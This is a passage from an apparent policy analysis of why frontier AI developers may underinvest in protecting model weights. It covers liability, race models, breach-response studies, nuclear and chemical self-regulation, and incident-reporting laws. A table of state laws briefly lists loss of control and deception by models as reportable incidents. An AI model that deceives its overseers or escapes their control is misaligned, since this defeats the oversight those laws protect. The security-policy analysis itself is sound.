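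If courts made a developer pay for all the harm from a theft, it would bear the full loss of 50,000 and choose to spend 90 at the original 2% risk. The law could then correct the problem without anyone telling the developer which defences to build.

A company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability as though it cost $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in damage, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that is too dangerous and then spend too little on safety.

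Suppose the invented developer could lose at most 18,000 before it went bankrupt. Under strict liability, which makes it pay whether or not it was careful, it would act as though a theft cost 18,000 and spend 50 on security instead of 90. A large company such as Google has far greater assets than a start-up, so it would underspend for this reason only if the harm were enormous.

Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If courts set proper care at 90, the developer can avoid liability by spending that amount. It still bears a 0.2% chance of losing its own 2,000, so its total expected cost is 94. If it were careless, its cheapest option would be to spend 50 and face an expected loss of 60, for a total of 110. It would therefore spend 90, even though it could never pay for the full harm. Carelessness would be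 cheaper only if the most it could lose was below about 13,500.

A negligence rule works this well only if courts can recognise proper care. Courts would find that difficult in cases against AI developers while security standards and audit methods are unfinished. Victims might also struggle to prove that an attacker had used a stolen model. A developer that expects few successful lawsuits has less to fear from either rule.

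Governments could require developers to buy insurance for the full harm. The premium would then give a developer a reason to take account of damage it could not afford to pay for. However, Shavell warns that this can backfire if the insurer cannot tell how careful a developer is. A careless developer would pay the same premium as a careful one, and the insurer would cover the damage. Without reliable audits, compulsory insurance could therefore reduce spending on security.

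Shavell also considers direct safety regulation, which does not depend on a company's assets. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the regulator knows what companies should do.

### How a race can weaken security

A developer may also hold back on security because protection takes time, which a rival could use to get ahead. The following invented example leaves out harm to other people to show that a race can leave the developers themselves worse off.

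Two developers share a market worth 200. Each can either protect its model properly, which delays release, or rush. If both protect or both rush, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes 160 and the other gets 40. A developer that rushes expects to lose 40 to theft.

| | B protects | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 40, B gets 120 |
| A rushes | A gets 120, B gets 40 | A gets 60, B gets 60 |

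If B protects its model, A earns 120 by rushing and 100 by protecting. If B rushes, A earns 60 by rushing and 40 by protecting. A therefore earns more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and earn 60, although each would have earned 100 if both had protected their models. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a fuller model of a race, in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety investment wins, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely a disaster becomes. In this model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each team dislikes the idea of another winning.

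Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Shared information about attacks can encourage companies to invest in security earlier, but information about a rival's progress may have the opposite effect. Their model covers disasters caused by the winning AI, not theft, so the results apply only partly to securing model weights.

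A publicised incident can end the race in the table if it raises the developers' estimate of the risk enough. If they learn that each of them would lose 70 from theft by rushing, instead of 40, protecting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The threshold is an expected loss of 60. An incident that raised their estimate from 40 to 55 would alarm both developers, but both would still rush, so incidents of slightly different severity could produce very different responses.

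### Reasons to expect more security than the race predicts

The table describes a single decision, but developers release models repeatedly. Suppose each developer protects its model until its rival rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A developer that rushes first gains 20 in that round, earning 120 instead of 100, and then loses 40 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, it does better to keep protecting its model.

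This arrangement requires developers to see what their rivals are doing. Unlike product releases, security levels are mostly not public, so a developer could cut its protection without its rival finding out. Either company might also believe that the next model will decide the race, and so have little reason to care about later rounds. Anthropic's promise to try to match better-protected rivals is a small step towards such an arrangement. Developers do not always put competition first, as the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

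Reputation could also make protection worth its cost, because a developer loses more money from a break-in if customers leave afterwards. But in the earlier example, a theft would have to cost the developer an extra 48,000 in lost business before it would spend 90. Customers also react only to failures they hear about, so concern for reputation gives a developer a reason to hide a break-in as well as to prevent one.

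The strongest objection to applying the race argument to theft is that the thief often gains while the victim loses. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a disaster hurts every team, even the careful ones. When a competitor steals an AI model, the developer that failed to protect it suffers most and may lose its lead. Fiercer competition therefore increases what a developer loses from delay, but it also increases what it loses from theft, and the second effect could be larger.

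A foreign government that stole a model to break into other countries' networks might not take any customers from the developer. The developer would then have little commercial reason to pay for stronger protection in advance, even if the theft did enormous harm.

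## What other companies do after a data breach

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company spends more on security after an incident if its managers realise they had underestimated the risk. Frontier AI developers have had too few incidents to show how often this happens. Other companies have had thousands of data breaches, and economists who compared the victims with similar companies that had none found that victims invest more in security afterwards, though usually not much more.

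### Security products after a ransomware attack

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays the attackers. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 US organisations that publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. The researchers matched each one to an organisation with no known attack, of similar size and in the same industry. They used a commercial database of installed technology to compare the two groups' security products in 2018 and 2022, before and after the attacks.

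The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that every organisation have products for five functions: identifying what it needs to protect, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. In 2018 the organisations that criminals later attacked had products for an average of 1.54 of these functions. By 2022 the average was 2.42.

The attacks did not cause all of that rise, because the other organisations were also adding products. Their average rose by 0.42, from 1.51 to 1.93. The difference-in-differences method uses that increase to estimate how much the victims' average would have risen without an attack, and subtracts it from the victims' actual rise of 0.88. This leaves an estimated effect of 0.46 using these rounded averages, or 0.47 in the paper's own calculation. Comparing only the victims before and after would have given an estimate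 almost twice as high.

Hajizada and colleagues made the calculation with a regression, which also gives a margin of error:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × attacked + β₂ × after + β₃ × attacked × after + ε

Y is the outcome, such as the number of functions covered. "Attacked" is 1 for victims and 0 for the others, "after" is 1 for 2022 and 0 for 2018, and ε covers everything else that affects the outcome. β₁ is the difference between the groups before the attacks, β₂ is the change among the organisations that were not attacked, and β₃ is the extra change among the victims.

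| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Estimated effect (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories covered, out of 12 | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories covered, out of 4 | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Total security products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.51 (not statistically significant) |

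The core categories include firewalls and software that controls who can log in to which systems. The first three effects are statistically significant, but the effect on the total number of products is not, because its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to more than three extra products. The victims did fill more of the gaps in their protection than the other companies, though they may have bought many more products in total or no more at all.

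The paper counts security products rather than spending, so a cheap antivirus program and an expensive monitoring system each count as one, and security staff are not counted. The 2022 figures come two or three years after the attacks, which gives some evidence that the changes lasted. But with only one later measurement, nobody can tell whether the effect was already fading.

Difference-in-differences gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the attacks. This is plausible because the groups had very similar protection in 2018, but the comparison includes no earlier year to show whether they were already diverging. Some organisations in the comparison group may also have suffered attacks they did not disclose. If they responded by buying security products, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

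This is a working paper, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It gives a total of 102 victims, but its counts of 36 in 2019 and 68 in 2020 add up to 104. It also reports that victims moved towards larger suppliers, but its 2022 average for victims' products from the largest suppliers (7.57) is higher than its average for products from all suppliers (6.51). The finding about suppliers is therefore less reliable than the one about coverage.

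The same method would work badly for frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them and an incident at one can change what the others do. If a researcher had used Anthropic as the comparison for OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, subtracting Anthropic's change from OpenAI's would have removed some of the incident's effect.

### Hiring and public attention

Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, used online job advertisements to study whom companies try to hire after a breach. Their data covered 1,435 organisations that had announced a breach and 87,628 that had not. They checked whether each organisation advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month, and compared the six months before a breach announcement with the six months after.

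After a breach, an organisation's chance of advertising a security job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points more than it did at the other organisations. This is a small change, since breached organisations advertised such jobs in about 25% of months overall. The difference was 1.3 points in the first three months after the breach and 3.4 points in the next three.

The chance of advertising for legal or public relations staff also rose by 2.1 points. The increase was 1.5 points in the first three months and 4.0 in the next three. These staff can deal with lawsuits and reporters, but they don't make another breach less likely. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), an earlier paper from the same project, found that public relations hiring came sooner than security hiring. The later draft grouped lawyers with public relations staff, which may have hidden this difference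 in timing.

The final version of the research estimated that an average breached company was willing to pay an extra $61,961 a year in wages for security, legal and public relations staff combined, which is roughly one person's salary. OpenAI's code red involved more than 250 people, so the average response is a poor guide to how much a company will do after an exceptional breach.

The breaches probably caused the extra hiring. When a company lost digital data to hackers or card fraud, the chance that it advertised a security job rose by 3.6 percentage points. The chance did not rise after a loss of paper documents or portable devices. Breaches also had no effect on advertisements for unrelated jobs, which would have increased too if the companies were simply growing.

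Bana and colleagues also tested whether public attention made a difference. For each breach, they measured how far news coverage of it exceeded the company's usual level of breach coverage over the previous six months. They then compared companies that had no breach with those whose breaches received a lot of attention and, separately, with those whose breaches received little.

After a breach with a lot of news coverage, companies were 6.6 percentage points more likely to advertise a security job, but not significantly more likely to advertise legal and public relations jobs. After a breach with little coverage, both kinds of advertisement increased slightly. The result was similar when attention was measured by Google searches, with a rise of 6.0 percentage points for security jobs after the most-searched breaches.

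This is more direct evidence about publicity than any of the AI cases except Anthropic's search of its records, because it separates breaches that attracted attention from breaches that did not. The breaches that made the news may also have been worse, which could explain the hiring. Among breaches of up to a million records, Bana and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of records lost and the amount of coverage. But the number of records does not measure how sensitive the data was or how careless the company had been, and they describe their evidence as suggestive.

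The data included only breaches that had become public, which rules out comparing them with secret ones. Job advertisements also do not show whether a company filled the post, hired a contractor or retrained its own staff.

Companies can sometimes limit the attention a breach gets. Bana and colleagues cite Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), who found that some companies may choose busy news days to announce breaches. The median company's loss in market value was $347 million on an ordinary day and $85 million when there was much more news than usual. If attention leads to security hiring, a company that announces a breach on a busy day may also avoid some of the pressure to hire.

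### Budgets, projects and boards

Companies are also more likely to raise security spending after an expensive breach, according to research that Hajizada and colleagues summarise. The research used a UK government survey in which businesses and charities described their most disruptive breach of the past year. Cost had a stronger effect when an outsider, such as a customer or the police, had discovered the breach. Discovery by an outsider made no significant difference by itself, perhaps because managers could still dismiss a cheap breach as bad luck. The survey recorded only whether spending had increased, not by how much.

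OpenAI's large response to the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim announced first, fits this pattern.

Higher spending after a breach can displace other work. Hajizada and colleagues report that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that companies spent more on information technology after a breach but started fewer new technology projects. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in new projects to "threat rigidity", a tendency to become less flexible under threat. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in spring 2026, though without a publicised break-in. Information technology spending covers much besides security, so Wang and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence of security investment.

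Company accounts rarely show security spending separately, but the American retailer Target announced a figure after hackers took the personal information of almost 70 million of its customers in late 2013. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Target announced improvements to its computer systems and card payments that cost $100 million.

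Kamiya and colleagues then looked for wider changes at 113 companies that had lost customers' financial information, matching each to a similar company that had not been attacked. They read the companies' annual filings to see whether the board or one of its committees was explicitly responsible for overseeing risk. Over the year of the attack and the two years after it, the share of companies with such oversight rose by 19 percentage points more among the victims than among the matched companies. By the last of those years the difference was 29 points, so the attention to risk did not fade after the news coverage ended.

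Boards also cut bonuses as a share of chief executives' total pay by 5 percentage points and replaced some of their stock options with restricted shares. Options reward an executive when the share price rises but cost little when it falls, so replacing them gave chief executives less reason to take risks.

Research spending did not change, and capital spending fell slightly in two of the three years. The boards were evidently more worried about risk, but giving an existing committee responsibility for it costs very little, and the accounts do not show how much the companies spent to reduce it.

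Kamiya and colleagues interpret the changes as evidence that boards learned something. In their model, an attack that reveals nothing new about a company's risks should not change its policies, provided the company has enough money. Few of the victims were short of money, so the boards probably concluded that the risks were greater than they had thought. Some may have overreacted to a frightening event, which the model also allows for.

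### Investing before or after a breach

Security investment made after a breach may do less good than investment made before one. Kwon and Johnson (2014) compared the two, which researchers call reactive and proactive investment, at American hospitals. Hospitals that had invested proactively had fewer later breaches, spent less on notifying patients and got more protection for their money, according to summaries by Hajizada and colleagues and in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues.

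This counts against the argument that a company can save money by waiting to see which attacks occur. In these hospitals, knowing how the first attack happened does not seem to have made up for the delay. However, hospitals that invest early may also be better run, and good management could prevent breaches regardless of when a hospital buys its defences.

Gandal and colleagues faced a related problem when they tried to establish whether security controls prevent incidents. They used survey answers from 993 Israeli companies about 20 controls. Six were basic: strong passwords, two-factor authentication, up-to-date software, software still supported by its maker, malware detection and encryption. Even after allowing for size, industry and internet use, companies with all six were about 10 percentage points *more* likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year.

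Companies often add security controls after an attack, and those that expect attacks buy more controls in the first place. The controls were not attracting attackers, but a survey that does not record when a company bought them makes good security look harmful.

To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects a company's chance of an incident only by affecting how many controls it has. Their variable was whether the company said it had fully followed security guidance that the Israeli government issued in 2017, at least a year and a half before the incidents in the survey.

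Companies that had followed the guidance were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six controls and about 6 points less likely to have had an incident. If the guidance reduced incidents only by leading companies to adopt the controls, dividing the second difference by the first gives the effect of having all six. The unrounded figures give a 38-point reduction in the risk of an incident. For large companies with high revenues that sold online and used cloud services, the estimated risk fell from 80% without the controls to 42% with them.

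The true effect could be quite different from this estimate. The result has a p-value of 0.09, which means that an estimate at least this far from zero would appear about 9% of the time if the controls had no effect. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. Companies that follow government guidance may also be more careful in other ways. Those with all six basic controls had an average of 18 of the 20 controls in the survey, compared with 13 for the rest, so some of the estimated effect may come from the other controls.

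Gandal and colleagues point out that some companies may have followed the guidance because they had already been attacked. This would bias the results in the opposite direction, making the controls look less effective than they are. The survey also counted attacks that a security team stopped, and a company with good detection will notice more of those.

Together with the hospital results, this suggests that investing in security after a breach can reduce the risk of another but is a poor substitute for acting earlier. A company that loses customer records can still protect the next set by investing later, but an AI developer that loses its model weights can protect only future models.

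### Why AI developers may respond differently

Most of the companies in these studies had lost customers' data or the use of their own systems. In Kamiya and colleagues' study, share prices fell significantly only when attackers took personal financial information. The published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), reports that shareholders then lost much more than the direct cost of the attack. A thief who copied model weights could leave customer data untouched and the service running, so customers and investors might put less pressure on the developer.

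Bana and colleagues found that the extra hiring came almost entirely from service companies. They suspect this was because these companies hold more sensitive customer data. Manufacturers and other goods producers showed no clear response, though there were too few for a precise estimate. The theft of model weights may be more like the theft of a manufacturer's designs than the theft of credit card numbers.

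Every victim in these studies also knew about the attack. The studies therefore provide evidence mostly about ransomware and the theft of customer records, which tend to be discovered, and very little about espionage, which often stays hidden.

The ransomware victims could also buy most of what they needed. In 2018 they had products for fewer than two of the five functions, and many suppliers sold the firewalls and login controls they lacked. Managers who did not know what to choose could copy other companies. Gandal and colleagues report that Shao, Siponen and Liu (2020) found Finnish security managers doing this.

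A frontier developer already has these products but could still be unable to stop a leading state. Nobody sells SL5 protection ready-made, so a developer that decided to pay for it the day after a theft would wait years for much of it.

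## What the nuclear and chemical industries did after major accidents

A nuclear meltdown or a leak of poisonous gas can turn the public against every company that runs similar plants, including those with good safety records, whereas a data breach usually hurts one company and its customers. After accidents of this kind in 1979 and 1984, the American nuclear and chemical industries set up safety schemes for all their member companies. The nuclear industry sent inspectors into every plant, but the chemical industry let companies assess themselves for more than a decade.

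### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter (Claims Journal, 2010). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over 100 interviews, describes an appalling state of safety at nuclear plants before the accident.

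Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the position of nuclear operators. They all needed the government's permission to run their plants, and even the best operator could lose that permission after an accident at the worst plant. Public reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission thought oil companies were in a similar position, writing that their industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*). Careful operators therefore had a selfish reason to pay for inspections of careless ones.

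At the time of the commission's report, INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Only 26 utilities ran these reactors. INPO also evaluates the utilities' head offices, accredits their training and analyses accidents and other events, as it explains in a section of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

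Much of INPO's influence comes from criticism by peers. According to an account the NRC published, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities. An executive whose plant performed badly therefore had to face people who understood the work and whose own companies would suffer if the plant had an accident.

The NRC, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", backed up the peer pressure with its power to close a plant. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

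Insurance could add financial pressure. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that, after Deepwater Horizon, the oil spill commission considered an INPO-style system that might share its evaluations with insurers as well as regulators. Insurers that saw the evaluations could charge careless companies more, which would ease Shavell's worry about compulsory insurance.

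Rees judged INPO a surprising success, and King and Lenox note that he credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO evaluated every plant, so there were no uninspected American plants to compare. Federal rules also changed substantially between 1979 and 1985, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes. And meltdowns are so rare that even a badly run plant can go decades without one.

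INPO watches more frequent events for this reason. It collects data on component performance, power output and incidents at each plant, according to INPO's Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO was still doing this 47 years after the accident, which is evidence that the industry's response lasted.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

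In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, created Responsible Care in October 1989, almost five years after the Bhopal accident. Every member had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

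Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the CMA a report signed by the chief executive. A board member described the CMA's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their toxic chemical emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The rest formed the comparison group.

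They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions, E*, from its size and branch of the industry that year, and subtracted the prediction from its actual weighted emissions, E:

Relative emissions = E − E*

A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than others like it. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

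Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more polluting than others in their sector. After the programme began, members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.80. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they found no evidence in either test that membership helped. The second test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the founding members.

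Toxicity-weighted emissions across the chemical industry fell by almost half. Companies outside Responsible Care cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members.

Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But a later paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used different methods and found a worse result. It used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

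The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Their presentation defined an accident as one that caused at least one death or put three people in hospital. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

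If both results are right, members worked harder to prevent failures that people notice. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas neighbours may never connect a slow release of toxic chemicals with a particular factory.

### What enforcement and outside checks added

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | 26 utilities | 130 to 160 of the companies King and Lenox studied |
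| Who checked | INPO's inspectors | Each company checked itself |
| What a poor performer risked | Criticism from other chief executives, and closure by the NRC | Gentle pressure, and an expulsion that had never happened |

King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care failed because companies could gain the reputation of membership without following its codes. Heavily polluting companies had the most reason to join, and nobody outside the programme could tell them apart from members that followed the codes. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing by protecting it.

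A trade association is badly placed to set safety standards for its members because its job is to defend them. The oil spill commission found this conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil companies and also lobbied on the companies' behalf. Industry representatives told the commission that the institute's standards had come to require only what almost any operator could already do.

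The chemical association may have protected its members' reputations. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to others in the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up its programme. This helped members but also weakened their reason to police one another. Nuclear operators had no such protection, because the NRC could still close their plants.

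The comparison between the two industries has limits. King and Lenox note that nuclear power had fewer companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. Chemical companies would have had more trouble agreeing on penalties, and antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish one another.

According to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry had by then replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

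Third-party certification does not seem to have helped much. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after certification was introduced, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

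These results do not rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are too rare to measure precisely. But they suggest that a certificate alone cannot do what INPO did. An auditor can hold a company only to the programme's standards. If the new system still let companies choose their own targets, a company could have passed its audit while polluting as much as before. Certification also gave the industry no equivalent of the NRC's power to shut a plant.

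### How long companies remember

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, measured how long American coal mines stayed safer after a disaster. His federal accident records from 1983 to 2006 covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents. A fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years, according to BYU News (*On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*). The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before.

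Minor accidents taught much less. They reduced the risk of a fatal one by 7% for a year, and then the effect disappeared.

Madsen could not establish why the lessons of accidents faded at mines, but he pointed out that 37% of mining employees leave their jobs each year. If all employees were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those at a mine during an accident would still work there five years later. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so most new employees would never see one.

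After a fatal accident at one mine, a fatal accident at any other American mine also became about 2.5% to 3% less likely. Across more than 34 mines of equal risk, a 2.5% reduction prevents more deaths than an 85% reduction at a single mine. The effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years. Madsen thought this was probably because regulation tightened.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found a similar cycle in the drug industry. They developed their theory from the losses of NASA's space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and tested it on 146 companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error in that period, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent warning to its label.

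After an error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Haunschild and her colleagues read this as a shift from innovation to safety, which weakened over time. But they counted a regulator's refusal to approve a drug as an error, so some of the extra testing may have been done to win approval.

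In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro gave two reasons why attention to safety fades after a failure. The press and public move on, and a period without errors makes managers feel safer than they are. New products and cost cuts then seem more urgent than safety.

In 2000, the oil company BP had three potentially deadly accidents within two weeks at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland, and its chief executive told staff that BP would learn from them. In March 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The oil spill commission's chapter cites a federal investigation which found that BP had never systematically reviewed its refineries worldwide after Grangemouth, and that it had set a 25% budget cut at Texas City for 2005.

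Injury rates mostly reflect slips and sprains, not the condition of pipes and pressure equipment. BP's rates of injuries and spills fell by about 75% between 1999 and 2009, which gave the company some reason to think it was getting safer, but in 2010 eleven people died on the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling a well for BP.

The US Navy did much better. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine to something other than combat about once every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE within 54 days. The programme gave authority over safety to officials who were not responsible for cost or schedule, and required certification throughout a submarine's life. By the time of the commission's report, the Navy had lost no certified submarines. The Navy has no competitors or shareholders, which makes such rules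 easier to keep. But its inspections, like INPO's, did not depend on people remembering the accident.

### Failures that nobody sees

People knew within hours or days that each of these accidents was serious and which company's plant or mine was responsible. Even so, the chemical industry took almost five years to create a programme, which set no targets. The average coal mine's response to deaths at its own site faded in about the same time.

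Unlike a nuclear or chemical accident, the theft of an AI model's weights may leave no evidence. The developer cannot learn from a theft it has not discovered, and the public has no reason to lose trust in the industry. If a rival later releases a very similar model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the rival used stolen weights, copied the original through distillation or developed the model independently. Other developers would also not know whose security had failed. Nuclear operators pressured their weakest member because they could identify it, and AI developers could do the same only if someone inspected their security before a theft came to light.

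## Whether disclosure rules raise security investment

Governments can require developers to report security incidents, which reveals some failures that companies might have kept secret. They can also require developers to publish their security practices before anything has gone wrong, which gives outsiders a written promise to hold the company to.

Reporting and publication duties can affect security investment without setting a budget for it. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, a reporting duty makes a breach more expensive for the company, because customers, investors or officials may react to it. Reports may also warn other developers about a risk they share. A publication duty makes it riskier for a company to neglect protection it has said it has.

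### The rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first of three similar state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in summer 2026.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

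| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
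| What they publish about security | A framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights | A similar framework | A similar framework and a summary of a yearly outside audit | A summary of their framework, where this helps to reduce risk |
| Incidents they report | Access to weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | Similar to California | Similar to California | Serious harm and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
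| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 for other incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

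California's law requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, including theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's amended law also covers access that causes harm (Bloomberg Government, *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*). Illinois probably has the same limit, because its definitions closely follow those of the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

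New York nearly had a stronger rule. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes what appears to be the version before the amendment, which required developers to report events, including unauthorised access to weights, that suggested the model could cause critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Under the present wording, a thief could hold a copy for a year before hurting anyone with it, and even then the developer might never connect the injury with the theft. The EU code is the only one of the four that clearly covers the theft itself.

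The reports are also mostly confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, and Illinois lets the state withhold certain reports, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). From January 2028, Illinois will publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Customers and rivals may therefore learn little from the summary, and most of the pressure to improve has to come from officials who read the full reports.

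According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a report to New York officials must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The listed requirements do not include what the company will change or spend.

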